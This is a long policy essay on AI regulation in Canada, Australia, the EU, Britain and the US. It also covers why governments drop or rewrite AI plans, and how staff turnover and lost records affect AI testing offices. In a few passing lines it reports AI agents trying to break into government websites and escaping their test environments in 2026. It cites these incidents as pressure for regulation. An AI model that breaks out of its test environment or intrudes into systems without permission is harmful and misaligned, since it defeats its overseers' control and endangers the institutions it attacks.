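In September 2023 the government launched a voluntary code for generative AI, which companies were to follow until the Act came into force. The code is still in place, although the Act never took effect. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded two months before the prorogation, also continued to operate. Neither gives the government the power to demand anything, which mattered more after reports in autumn 2026 that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website.

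### Australia: a choice with reasons

In September 2024 Ed Husic, Australia's industry minister, published a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails on AI in high-risk settings. Developers and users of these systems would have had to manage risks, test models before and after release, keep records, allow for human intervention and show that they had complied. The most capable general-purpose models would have counted as high-risk because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Husic asked for views on three ways to introduce the guardrails: amending existing laws, passing a framework law that other laws would refer to, or passing a single AI Act.

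On the same day, the government published a voluntary standard with ten guardrails. The first nine matched the mandatory set, so companies could practise what the law would require.

Labor won re-election in Australia in May 2025, but Husic lost his post to Tim Ayres. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, urged ministers to pause the mandatory guardrails until they had finished reviewing existing law for gaps. It thought that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, and that broad new rules should be a last resort. In October new official guidance reduced the voluntary standard's ten guardrails to six practices. In December the government published a National AI Plan that included neither the mandatory guardrails nor an AI Act.

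Australian ministers gave two main reasons for not creating an economy-wide AI regime. First, laws on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and workplace safety already apply to AI, and the regulators who enforce them know their own industries. Second, a new regime would add costs and might discourage investment before anyone had shown that it was necessary. The ministers also promised A$29.9 million for an AI safety institute to advise those regulators.

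Australia's reliance on existing law is a deliberate choice, and for many uses of AI it is a sensible one. A bank that refuses loans unfairly breaks the same law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. The reasoning is weaker for frontier models, because no existing regulator is responsible for checking whether a model might break out of its test environment. Hacking laws generally require a person who meant to break in, and there may be no such person when an AI agent does it unprompted. The reported attacks on Australian government bodies in 2026 give ministers better evidence of a gap than they had when they published the plan. The Productivity Commission's test was to legislate where existing law falls short, and that test now supports looking at frontier models again.

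The institute has the same weakness as its British counterpart. It can advise regulators but cannot compel developers to act. Keeping the tenth guardrail, on proving compliance, only for the most capable models would have cost the wider economy very little.

### The European Union: new dates for a law in force

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were to take effect in stages. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to decide who gets credit. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

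In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked for more time, mainly because the technical standards were late. Under the Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. Without standards, each company must work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means, and defend its answer to a regulator. The European standards bodies were due to finish in April 2025 but missed the date by a wide margin. Several member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission itself missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

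The Commission first proposed that the main high-risk duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates and agreed on them in May 2026.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, from December 2026 |
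| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Fixed dates were the better design. Employees of the companies that the Act regulates sit on the committees that write the standards, so a start date that depended on the standards would have given them a reason to work slowly. Companies that wanted to prepare would also have had no fixed date to plan around.

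Critics suspected another motive. More than forty European executives had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause, Trump's administration had complained about European technology rules, and the Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify regulation and make European companies more competitive. Over a hundred civil society groups called the wider package a rollback of people's rights. Both explanations can be true. The standards were missing, but a Commission keener on the duties could have pressed the standards bodies harder in 2024 and 2025. The sixteen extra months also burden the people whom such systems assess in the meantime, but not the companies that asked for the delay.

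Still, this was a postponement in the strict sense, and it was fairly hard to obtain. The Commission had to publish its reasons and win the agreement of two other institutions before August 2026, or the original dates would have applied. In Britain, Kyle needed no vote to postpone a bill he had not introduced. The EU duties on general-purpose systems, which matter most for frontier models, kept their dates.

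In 2022 the Commission proposed a related directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That leaves people who want compensation to rely on national law and on the Union's revised rules for defective products, which member states had until December 2026 to adopt.

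## Elections and changes of government

In Britain, Canada and Australia, ministers gave up AI laws that their own parties had proposed. That sits awkwardly with a popular explanation for rewritten plans, which blames elections:

1. Voters reward politicians for announcing things more than for finishing them.
2. Safety work costs money and goodwill now, and its benefits come later.
3. A new leader gains nothing by finishing a rival's plan.
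4. Politicians therefore announce plans early, and their successors replace them after the next election.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If voters rewarded finished work, a new leader could take credit for completing a nearly finished plan. If safety work produced results quickly, the first leader would have a reason to hurry. If successors were happy to continue a rival's work, plans might move slowly, but they would survive.

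### Whether voters reward announcements

Some of the best evidence on unfinished government work comes from Ghana, where local governments often start building schools, clinics and latrines but don't finish them. *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects* (Williams, 2016) uses a database of more than 14,000 entries on small projects, compiled from districts' progress reports for 2011 to 2013. It estimates that districts never finish about a third of the projects they start, and that they spend nearly a fifth of their capital budgets on those unfinished projects. The same money would pay for 667 more three-room schools every year.

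The median unfinished project in Ghana was 60% complete. If announcing a school won as many votes as opening one, politicians would stop work soon after announcing it. Districts finished projects at about the same rate in 2012, when Ghana held a presidential election, as in the years before and after. The central government finished its own projects at a slightly higher rate in the election year than in those other years. Williams also cites three studies in which Ghanaian voters rewarded the governing party for infrastructure it had delivered.

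This evidence applies poorly to AI safety. Anyone in a Ghanaian village can see whether the school has a roof, but few voters can tell whether officials tested a model properly, or at all. So the premise may hold for model testing even if it fails for schools.

Politicians sometimes time their announcements to avoid attention. In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, a study of four decades of executive orders, Djourelova and Durante found that presidents were more likely to sign orders the day before other big stories dominated the news when their opponents controlled at least part of Congress. Biden's AI order did not fit this pattern. Although Republicans held the House of Representatives, he signed it two days before the Bletchley summit, when reporters were already writing about AI. Presidents probably try to avoid coverage of orders they expect critics to attack, and Biden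 seems to have expected this one to be popular.

### Costs now, benefits later

The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election returns with federal spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated fifteen dollars of later damage. Testing that keeps a dangerous AI model off the market is also preparation, and when it works, nobody can point to the accident it prevented.

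A president's term makes this worse. Suppose a safety programme takes 18 months to build and then prevents harm at a steady rate for ten years. A president who starts it on the first day of a four-year term is in office for 30 months, or a quarter, of the benefit. One who starts it 33 months into the term, as Biden did when he signed his AI order, sees no benefit before the term ends.

Some safety work does produce benefits quickly, as the British pilots for finding weaknesses in government code did. Testing and reporting duties also need not cost the government much, since companies bear most of the immediate cost. But companies object to these duties before the public credits the government for them.

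### What a successor gains

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied how long American executive orders from 1937 to 2013 lasted, using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The method estimates the chance that a president revokes an order in a given year if it has lasted until then. It can include orders still in force when the data end, which a simple average of lifespans would have to leave out. Thrower found that an order's lifespan depends on its own features and on changes in the political climate. Orders that presidents issued during conflict with Congress tended to last longer, which Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes to better drafting and wider agreement.

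Based on that finding, Biden's AI order and the two that Trump signed in his first term should all have been fairly durable, because the other party held the House when each was signed. Only Trump's two survived a change of party in the White House.

In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky rechecked Thrower's analysis. They corrected errors in the data, including 65 orders with the wrong revoking president, and got broadly similar results. But when they changed which other factors the model controlled for, most results changed in size and some reversed direction. The finding that held up best was that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

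A simpler test was whether a president revoked an order during the next presidential term. The chance was about 11% overall, and about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. That is a large effect relative to 11%, but a successor from the rival party still leaves most orders alone. Since 1937, presidents have revoked only about a quarter of all orders.

Other counts suggest that the change of party matters even less. According to Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders*, the average annual reversal rate was 7.8% after the White House changed party and 7.1% after it passed between presidents of the same party. One likely reason is that most orders are routine, such as changes to pay grades, and candidates don't campaign against them. The average over thousands of orders is therefore a poor guide to whether a new president will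 reverse an order they attacked by name as a candidate.

A president's party can also be a poor predictor of whether an executive order will last. Executive Order 11246, which Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965, barred federal contractors from discriminating. According to Brookings' *An executive order explainer*, it stayed in force under every president, including Trump in his first term, until Trump revoked it in his second.

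Elections matter more clearly for programmes that Congress creates. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked 2,059 federal programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. Congress cut, altered or ended many of them, and did so more often when control of Congress switched parties, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The number of programmes ending rose sharply in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

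A president can also gain from a revocation that changes nothing. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described the orders as "obsolete or inactive", but major newspapers covered the revocation because it set a record. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment that the government had lent to local police, such as tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. The Defense Department had little use for much of it and scrapped it. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but Lowande and Poznansky found that this had no practical effect on what the police received.

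Presidents have revoked 21% of the executive orders whose results a successor cannot take back, such as selling land or moving troops, compared with 30% of other orders. Biden's AI order mostly belongs to the second group because it told agencies to write rules, reports and guidance. A president can cancel such instructions with a signature, but replacing them takes months. In PBS's *The power of presidential executive orders and their limits*, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige made this point about Trump's first day back in office, saying that the revocations would take effect at once while some of the other orders were only "plans to make plans". Trump's own AI order was of that type, with an action plan due six months later.

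New leaders sometimes continue a rival's work if they can put their own name on it. Lutnick denounced the institute he inherited but kept most of its tasks, and the budget office replaced Biden's memo on agencies' use of AI with one that contained many of the same duties. Leaders may therefore gain much more from finishing a rival's plan under a new title than under the original one. If so, a new name after an election can be a sign that the work will continue.

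### Rewriting without an election

Britain had a habit of replacing its policies long before it had an AI policy. *All Change*, a 2017 report by the think tank the Institute for Government, found that Parliament had passed 28 major laws on further education in 30 years, under 48 secretaries of state, and that governments had produced three industrial strategies in a decade.

The governing party changed only twice in those thirty years, so many of the 28 laws probably altered arrangements that the same party had made. The same happened in industrial policy. Theresa May's strategy followed one from a coalition led by her own party, and Boris Johnson, another Conservative, dropped hers in 2021. In the Institute for Government's *Policy reinvention leads to huge waste and little progress*, Emma Norris, who wrote the study with Robert Adam, said the churn "is not simply a result of changes in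 government". She blamed a tendency to recreate policies instead of committing to stable ones.

Rewriting a policy costs money even when the new version is no worse than the old one. Cameron's *Learning the lessons from Whitehall history* cites a Cabinet Office report that put the total cost of rehashing old policies as high as £500 million. Cameron also notes that closing a department and reopening it under a slightly different name costs at least £15 million in the first year. Burnham split a department among several others, which may well have cost more.

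Williams' work in Ghana helps to explain how a government can abandon its own projects. He asked why a government that had started a school would not finish it. He set aside changes of government, which researchers already recognised as a cause of unfinished work, and the same party won the elections of 2008 and 2012.

Builders were stopping work because districts had stopped paying them. He tested the more obvious explanation, corruption, by comparing the share of the contract price that a district had paid with the share of the building work that the contractor had done. If contractors were taking the money and leaving, payments would have run ahead of the work. But on unfinished projects, districts had underpaid by 10% or more over three times as often as they had overpaid by that much.

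Williams blames broken bargains between local politicians. Each member of a district assembly wants a project in their own area and promises to support the others' projects in return. A member whose area already has its school has little reason to keep that promise. Because districts pay contractors in stages, members can try to spend the money on something new each time a payment is due.

He could test this because districts drew on two similar funds with different rules. Foreign donors paid for most of one fund, and districts using it had to budget for finishing existing projects before starting new ones. The central government paid for the other, which had no such rule. The same local politicians and officials ran projects under both funds. After three years, districts had finished 78.5% of the donor-funded projects and 64.0% of the government-funded ones.

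The gap in completion rates also depended on local politics. In districts where the ruling party had won only about a fifth of the vote, annual completion rates were about 17 points higher for donor-funded projects than for the government's. Where it had won almost nine-tenths, there was no gap. A party that dominates an assembly can apparently hold its members to their bargains without the rule that a divided assembly needs. Donors' projects may have differed from the government's in ways the records do not show, but the gap persisted when Williams compared projects of the same type in the same district and year.

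The British government in 2026 resembled one of the divided districts. Between June and November, ministers funded an incident centre, promised a similar capability without mentioning the centre, and created a cabinet committee on AI. No rule made them finish one of these before announcing the next. This is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that ministers stopped paying for the centre. But this pattern doesn't require an election or a hostile successor, and the events in London involved neither.

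### How the AI cases line up

The table sets out ten decisions about AI plans and whether the party in power or the leader had changed in the year before.

| Decision | Party in power | Leader | Fit with the electoral argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden kept Trump's two AI orders, 2021 | Changed | Changed | Poor |
| Trump revoked Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Changed | Changed | Good |
| Kyle renamed the British institute, February 2025 | Changed | Changed | Timing fits, but testing continued |
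| Lutnick renamed the American office, June 2025 | Changed | Changed | Timing fits, but testing continued |
| Kyle postponed the British bill for a second time, June 2025 | Changed | Changed | Poor, as he was postponing his own party's plan |
| Canada's government declined to revive its AI Act, June 2025 | Same | Changed | Partial |
| Australia's government dropped its guardrails, December 2025 | Same | Same | Poor |
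| Trump gave the NSA the main role in testing models for hacking, June 2026 | Same | Same | Poor |
| Burnham broke up the technology department, July 2026 | Same | Changed | Partial |
| Trump and six companies signed the accord, September 2026 | Same | Same | Poor |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the proportions mean little. But only the January 2025 revocation clearly fits the electoral argument. It is also the best-known case, which may be why the argument sounds more convincing than it is.

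Trump's two early AI orders survived the change of party in 2021, even though Biden revoked many of Trump's other directives. Neither order cost companies much, and agencies were doing so little to carry them out that nobody had a reason to object. In the mathematical model in *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a president's order can last for a different reason: it strengthens a group that was too weak to win on its own, and the opposition softens. No such group seems to have formed around the early AI orders. Safety advocates should take little comfort from the orders' survival, since they lasted because they were harmless.

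Some of the awkward cases fit better if the argument is about new leaders rather than new parties, because a new leader wants to look different from the last one even when both belong to the same party. Burnham and Carney each replaced a prime minister from their own party and still reorganised or dropped inherited plans. Thrower has observed that all recent presidents revoke orders, especially in their first year, and the rates of reversal are nearly equal after same-party and opposite-party handovers.

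Even this version does not explain Trump's changes in 2026, because he was changing his own plans. The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 could still have played a part. Trump signed the accord five weeks before them, and its first deadlines came a month after them, as we would expect if he wanted the announcement more than the work. But the accord also followed a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, and those would have put pressure on any president at any point in the term.

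Leaders only sometimes announce AI plans early in their terms. Labour promised an AI law less than two weeks after taking office, and Trump signed order 14179 on the third day of his second term. But Trump signed his first AI order more than two years into his first term and his second after losing the 2020 election. Biden waited almost three years. Plans announced late in a term are the most exposed to an election, so a president who wanted a plan to last would have started sooner.

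### The right to reverse

There is a strong democratic argument that replacing plans is part of what elections are for, although the discussion so far has treated a replaced plan as a loss. If a new government had to continue everything the last one had started, voters could not change policy by changing who was in office.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order is one of the strongest examples for people who defend such reversals. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump won and repealed it on his first day in office. People who think the order was good policy can call the repeal a mistake, but the party had told voters about it before the election.

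A new president has less obligation to keep a predecessor's executive order than to keep a statute, because Congress never voted on the order. Leaving such orders to one person has the advantage that the public can see who made a policy and who ended it, and can vote accordingly. Making orders harder to cancel would protect all of them. A rule that had saved Biden's order would now help preserve Trump's order 14179 against a later president who wanted stricter safety rules.

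Probably hardly anybody chose a president in 2024 because of AI, but the same is true of almost every policy in every election. A government that could act only on the issues that decided the vote would be unable to do most of its job.

A better objection is that the mandate covered only part of the executive order. Neither of the platform's complaints applied to the rule on screening DNA orders, which the White House was soon recommending again in nearly the same form. The president may have been entitled to cancel the whole executive order, but doing so wasted some of the work that agencies, companies and researchers had done to prepare for its rules.

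The democratic defence is much weaker for governments that drop their own promises. Labour campaigned for binding rules on the most powerful models and won. In December 2026, Reynolds departed from what Labour had told voters by rejecting a legal duty to test those models. Burnham had not faced a general election as prime minister. Ministers may change their minds when they have good reasons, and voters can judge Reynolds's at the next election. Australian voters had less to go on, because Labor went into the May 2025 election with its proposal for mandatory guardrails still undecided. The government dropped the proposal seven months later.

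So the change that best fits the electoral argument is also the easiest to defend on democratic grounds. Changes that no election brought about are harder to defend. In the summer of 2026, for example, an order reportedly stopped the American testing office from publishing its results on frontier models, though no candidate had asked voters about this.

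## Staff turnover and the loss of institutional memory

A government can keep its leader and its policy and still lose the officials who were doing the work. Staff turnover is the rate at which ministers, appointees and officials leave their posts and are replaced. Institutional memory is the knowledge of its own past decisions, reasons and mistakes that an organisation can still use. A government can lose staff without losing institutional memory, or the reverse, though people often treat the two losses as the same.

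In spring 2011, Britain's new coalition government was disbanding a cross-government team at the Department of Health to save money. Kathy Melling, who worked in the team, spent her last weeks there archiving its material. The work was still a priority and a smaller team was to continue it, but nobody arranged a handover. Within weeks the new officials were writing to Melling for help, because they knew almost nothing about the subject and could not find the digital files she had left. Allott (2025) reports her view that the work would have been lost if she had not given colleagues her personal email address.

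In January 2023, the US Department of Veterans Affairs retired SoKAT, an AI system that supported suicide prevention, because it did not improve on existing tools by enough to justify its cost. The officials who had worked on it could still explain why to auditors, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), but they had never written down what they learned. Staff on the department's several other AI projects for suicide prevention could have used those lessons.

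### How departures stall a plan

Departures do the most harm to work that depends on personal contact. The American testing office gets access to models only by agreement with companies, so its staff need to know whom to ask. An agreement probably doesn't name the engineer who can supply a version without guardrails, or record which requests the company refused last time. A new official therefore has to negotiate with company staff who know the history of the arrangement better than government staff do.

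When staff leave, an agency can also lose the reasons for its past choices. *Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, 2024) describes this as losing the "why" behind what an agency does. For example, testers might drop a test because its results change whenever somebody rewords the question. If they record only the final list of tests, their successors may add the bad test back, or decide that the list is arbitrary and cut good tests.

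Small offices are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose each official has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, and only two of them know why the office made a decision. The chance that both have gone after three years is about 33%, or about 11% if four people know. A single paragraph explaining the decision, in a file that people can find, would preserve the reason more reliably than either group. The calculation assumes that people leave independently, which is too optimistic when a minister closes a whole team, as happened to Melling's.

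Finally, a departure can leave a task without an owner. A new official has new priorities and gets little credit for finishing a predecessor's work. Unless a manager explicitly reassigns the task, it can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Outsiders then find it hard to tell whether the task was cancelled or forgotten, as with Britain's missing incident centre.

### The directors of the American testing office

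Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The Commerce Department announced her appointment alongside that of Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST official, in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly came from the White House, where she had been a "driving force" behind the domestic parts of Biden's AI order, according to NIST (2024). As director, she secured the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Trump revoked the order. The new administration had not yet disclosed its plans for the institute, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

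In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the office. He was out within days, and accounts of his removal differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's version, in which Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when officials decided "to move in a different direction". According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that he was pushed out once the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

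At the time, the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply chain risk. If the *Post* is right, nobody connected an obvious line on Burns's CV with the dispute until after he was selected. He had not been there long enough to acquire any institutional memory, but when he left, the government lost someone who knew how two of the companies it tests build their models.

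His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent three years as a vice-president of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. On 20 July, three months after he was appointed, the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary". That may be true, but in April the department had announced him as "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. NDTV reported that the administration has not disclosed his reasons.

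Arvind Raman became acting director three weeks after he was sworn in as head of NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". It had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press story appeared on ABC News, and the post had by then been vacant for longer than Fall had held it. The White House lost an AI policy adviser in the same period. ARY News published *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* in the week in June when Trump signed his order on AI and security.

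The office's work fits the turnover explanation badly, despite the changes in its leadership. Kelly's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place for more than a year after she left, until the office renegotiated them. In May 2026, within weeks of Burns's removal, it signed up three more developers. Officials below the director presumably did much of that work, and they had not all left. The office published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute three days after the department confirmed Fall's resignation. By August OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the office more money and support, so the office had not lost touch with its most important contacts either.

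The vacancy probably does the most harm inside the government. Since July the administration has given the accord to a new task force and asked the office to report informally to the White House. A permanent director could argue for publishing test results or a role in checking the accord. Raman can too, but he also runs an agency of several thousand people. If reports that documents about the testing agreements were deleted are correct, the office has lost some of its files as well as its directors.

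### Losses at the parent agency

The office is part of NIST. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026), which uses data from the government's personnel office, reports that NIST's staff fell by 17% in the year after Trump took office, compared with about 10% for the whole federal civilian workforce. More than 700 people left NIST.

Only about 80 of them took the administration's main offer, the deferred resignation programme, which paid full salary for several months to people who agreed to leave. The data show no completed layoffs at NIST. Most of the losses therefore came in other ways, such as ordinary resignations and retirements. Zhang warns that the personnel office has redacted many employees' length of service, so outsiders cannot calculate how much experience the science agencies have lost.

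The administration froze hiring in January 2025, and new staff made up no more than 2% of the workforce at any of the science agencies Zhang examined, so this is not strictly turnover.

Kevin Stine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board in early 2026 that the laboratory, which works on standards and testing, had lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left. If nobody joined that year, it lost nearly a quarter of its staff. Senior people were among those who left NIST's computer security division. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, warned of "a loss of critical institutional knowledge" and expected NIST to produce less research that industry could use, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

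The evidence on output is more mixed than Reese's forecast. The laboratory checks whether commercial encryption products meet federal standards. David Hawes, who manages that programme, said its backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). He said this happened "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that the queue would be much shorter if they had stayed. Stine said the cuts had forced his staff to concentrate on fewer priorities, with emerging technologies and the administration's own goals at the top. AI testing should do comparatively well under those priorities, while work that no current leader has asked for is most likely to lapse.

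None of these figures counts the testing office separately. The Associated Press mentioned departures there but gave no count. NIST's losses therefore show that the agency around the office became weaker, but not how many of the office's own testers left.

### What researchers have found about turnover

The problem of officials changing jobs is best documented in Britain. *Moving on*, published by the Institute for Government in January 2019, put the cost of excessive turnover to the government at up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. It found that several departments, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, lost a quarter of their staff each year. The Treasury's welfare policy team and the housing ministry's homelessness team had changed almost entirely in three years. A team that lost a quarter of its staff each year would keep about 42% of its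 original members after three years, so these two must have lost people far faster.

The institute blamed the rules on pay and promotion. Officials can apply for any job in the civil service at any time, and because of a cap on pay they usually have to move to get a rise. Managers can do little to keep them.

The Cabinet Office later corrected one of the report's most striking claims, that senior civil servants stay in post for less than two years on average. The figure actually measured how long they had been in post when counted. If every official stayed exactly four years and start dates were evenly spread, a count on any given day would find an average of two years. The corrected figure is therefore compatible with postings of nearly four years, which would be long enough to see most AI policies through.

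Much of the turnover also happens within government. The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* puts total turnover at 13.6% in the year to March 2022, with moves between departments making up about a third of that. The true rate is higher, because nobody publishes figures for moves within a department. Officials who change departments can still answer a successor's emails. But the officials who move most tend to work in small policy departments in London, which do the same kind of work as AI policy. The Cabinet Office, which now houses Britain's AI minister, lost more than a quarter of its staff that year.

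British governments have also rewritten their plans to reduce turnover. In 1968 a government committee led by Lord Fulton complained that "key men rarely stay in one job longer than two or three years" (quoted in Sasse, *First degree churn*). Ministers returned to the problem in reform plans in 2012, 2016 and 2021. The 2021 plan introduced minimum expected terms for senior posts, but these are not contractual.

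Reorganising departments also slows implementation. The Institute for Government estimated in 2019 that setting up a department costs the government up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff adjust, on top of the direct cost. When ministers move a team to a new department, its people and files may go with it, but the team has to find out who now approves its spending, who runs its computers and which minister it answers to. The officials left waiting to be placed in a new department during Burnham's 2026 reorganisation kept their knowledge of AI policy but had a harder time using it.

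Some of the clearest evidence that turnover damages a public service comes from Brazil. The economists Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Where a new party took over, it replaced many more town staff, including teachers and head teachers. Test scores in town-run schools fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. There was no such fall in schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control, so a general decline in those towns can't explain the result.

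The effect is modest, roughly enough to move a child from the middle of a class of a hundred down two or three places. A new mayor may have changed other things in those schools besides the staff. The study still fits the American testing office better than most research on British officials, because a political leader chose and removed its directors. A British minister cannot normally replace a department's policy officials after an election.

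Studies differ on how much presidential elections change the staff of American federal agencies. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis followed the careers of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after presidential elections, especially early in a president's term and in agencies whose views differed from the president's. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found large partisan swings among political appointees but none in the civil service as a whole. Both findings can be true, because senior officials are a small part of the civil service and have the most contact with a new president's appointees. Neither study covers 2025, when the Trump administration set out to reduce the federal workforce.

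Spenkuch and his colleagues also found that when a change of president left a contracting official on the other side politically, budget overruns on that official's contracts rose by about 8% of the average overrun. Keeping experienced staff through a change of policy therefore preserves their knowledge, but they may be less enthusiastic about the work.

### Forgetting without departures

Stark and another political scientist, Brian Head, define institutional amnesia to include both deliberate and accidental forgetting by organisations inside and outside government. They look for memory in four places: formal records and routines, the stories that staff tell each other, outside organisations, and the versions of the past that politicians promote.

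The American testing office's institutional memory is held in several places. Its agreements and guidance are on file, and staff who have been there since 2024 know why the agreements took the form they did. The developers and the British institute, which tested models jointly with the office, also know some of the history. Losing a director mainly affects the unwritten history, which is one reason the office could carry on.

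Lutnick's complaint about the institute's "censorship and regulations" belongs in the last of the four places. Better filing would not have helped, because his own staff still knew that the institute had worked through voluntary agreements and written guidance and could have told him so. Stark points out that politicians who want change find a clear memory of the past inconvenient.

Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public management, argued in 2000 that governments were forgetting more even as computers let them store more. He later suggested that old-fashioned bureaucracies, with permanent staff and central files, remember better than the looser organisations that have replaced them. Stark, drawing on Pollitt, says one consequence of this forgetting is that governments recycle old ideas as new ones. His example is inquiries into disasters, which nearly always recommend better coordination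 between agencies. Agencies do coordinate better for a while, then stop as the memory of the disaster fades, and the next inquiry recommends it again.

Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government told Allott that freedom of information requests and public inquiries have made officials less candid on paper. Ministers can also discourage institutional memory. One official said that ministers dislike staff who "think they've seen it all before", and Melling recalled that colleagues saw her team as know-it-alls. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, blamed the loss of institutional memory on savings in the 1990s that closed the historical sections of most departments. The Foreign Office still has analysts who sit in on policy meetings and keep records. It has also had unusually low turnover for most of its history, so it is hard to tell how much of its good memory comes from the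 analysts.

The most direct test of institutional memory about AI is the GAO audit that found four agencies had no process for collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO's auditors examined 13 purchases, covering 44 contracts and agreements. They read the contracts, interviewed the officials in charge and checked the agencies' policies. The officials said no policy required them to record lessons, and the auditors confirmed this.

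At the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, staff found that a model for spotting disaster damage in aerial images was poor at telling one type of dwelling from another. They told the supplier but made no record for colleagues. FEMA then extended its use of the supplier for another year, so a team responding to the next hurricane could rely on the model without knowing about this weakness. FEMA also could not share another set of results with state and federal partners because it had not secured the rights to the data when it signed the contract, a mistake another agency could easily repeat.

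Teams that stayed together did learn. Officials on Maven, a Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse images, found that their early contracts were too vague to hold suppliers to account, and put firmer requirements in the later ones. But one programme's lessons did not help others, and officials at all the agencies GAO studied said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, and GAO reviewed the policies in force in September 2025, three months before agencies had to update them under the budget office's new memo. But all four agencies accepted the recommendation in April 2026 that they require officials to record lessons, which suggests that the updates had not fixed the problem. The Defense Department planned in June 2022 to produce a toolkit for buying AI, with standard contract clauses and criteria for evaluating systems,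 and was still working on it more than three years later.

### When turnover and forgetting help

Turnover can bring in skills that a government lacks, and in AI it is often the only way to get them. People who know how to test a frontier model mostly work for the developers. An office that never hired from them would soon be testing outdated models with outdated methods. Mosher and Kingsley, early writers on public personnel quoted by Stark, said in 1936 that turnover should be high enough to prevent stagnation and low enough to reflect healthy working conditions. Later researchers have proposed an inverted U, in which performance first rises with turnover and then falls.

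Burns's appointment shows the benefit, and his removal shows how a government can waste it. NIST's losses are on the harmful side of any such curve, since it lost experienced people and could barely hire new ones. Secondments and moves between departments also spread knowledge within a government, and the American testing office might gain if some of its staff spent a year at the NSA.

Some forgetting is useful. Pablo Martin de Holan, who studies organisations, argues that a reform goes better if people actively unlearn the old way of working, because otherwise the old routines survive and officials adopt the reform only in part. Safety testers will probably need to do this often. A method that worked on chatbots may miss what an agent does with access to a computer network, and testers attached to the old method would waste time on it. But the office still needs to remember what the old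 method missed, or somebody will propose the method again under a new name.

### Whether departures cause dropped plans or follow from them

People also leave because a government has dropped their work. Britain's health department lost 51% of its staff to other departments or outside jobs in 2021/22, up from 14% the year before. The Institute for Government attributes this mostly to the department winding down its pandemic work. Those staff left because their work was finished or no longer wanted, so their departure did not end the pandemic programme.

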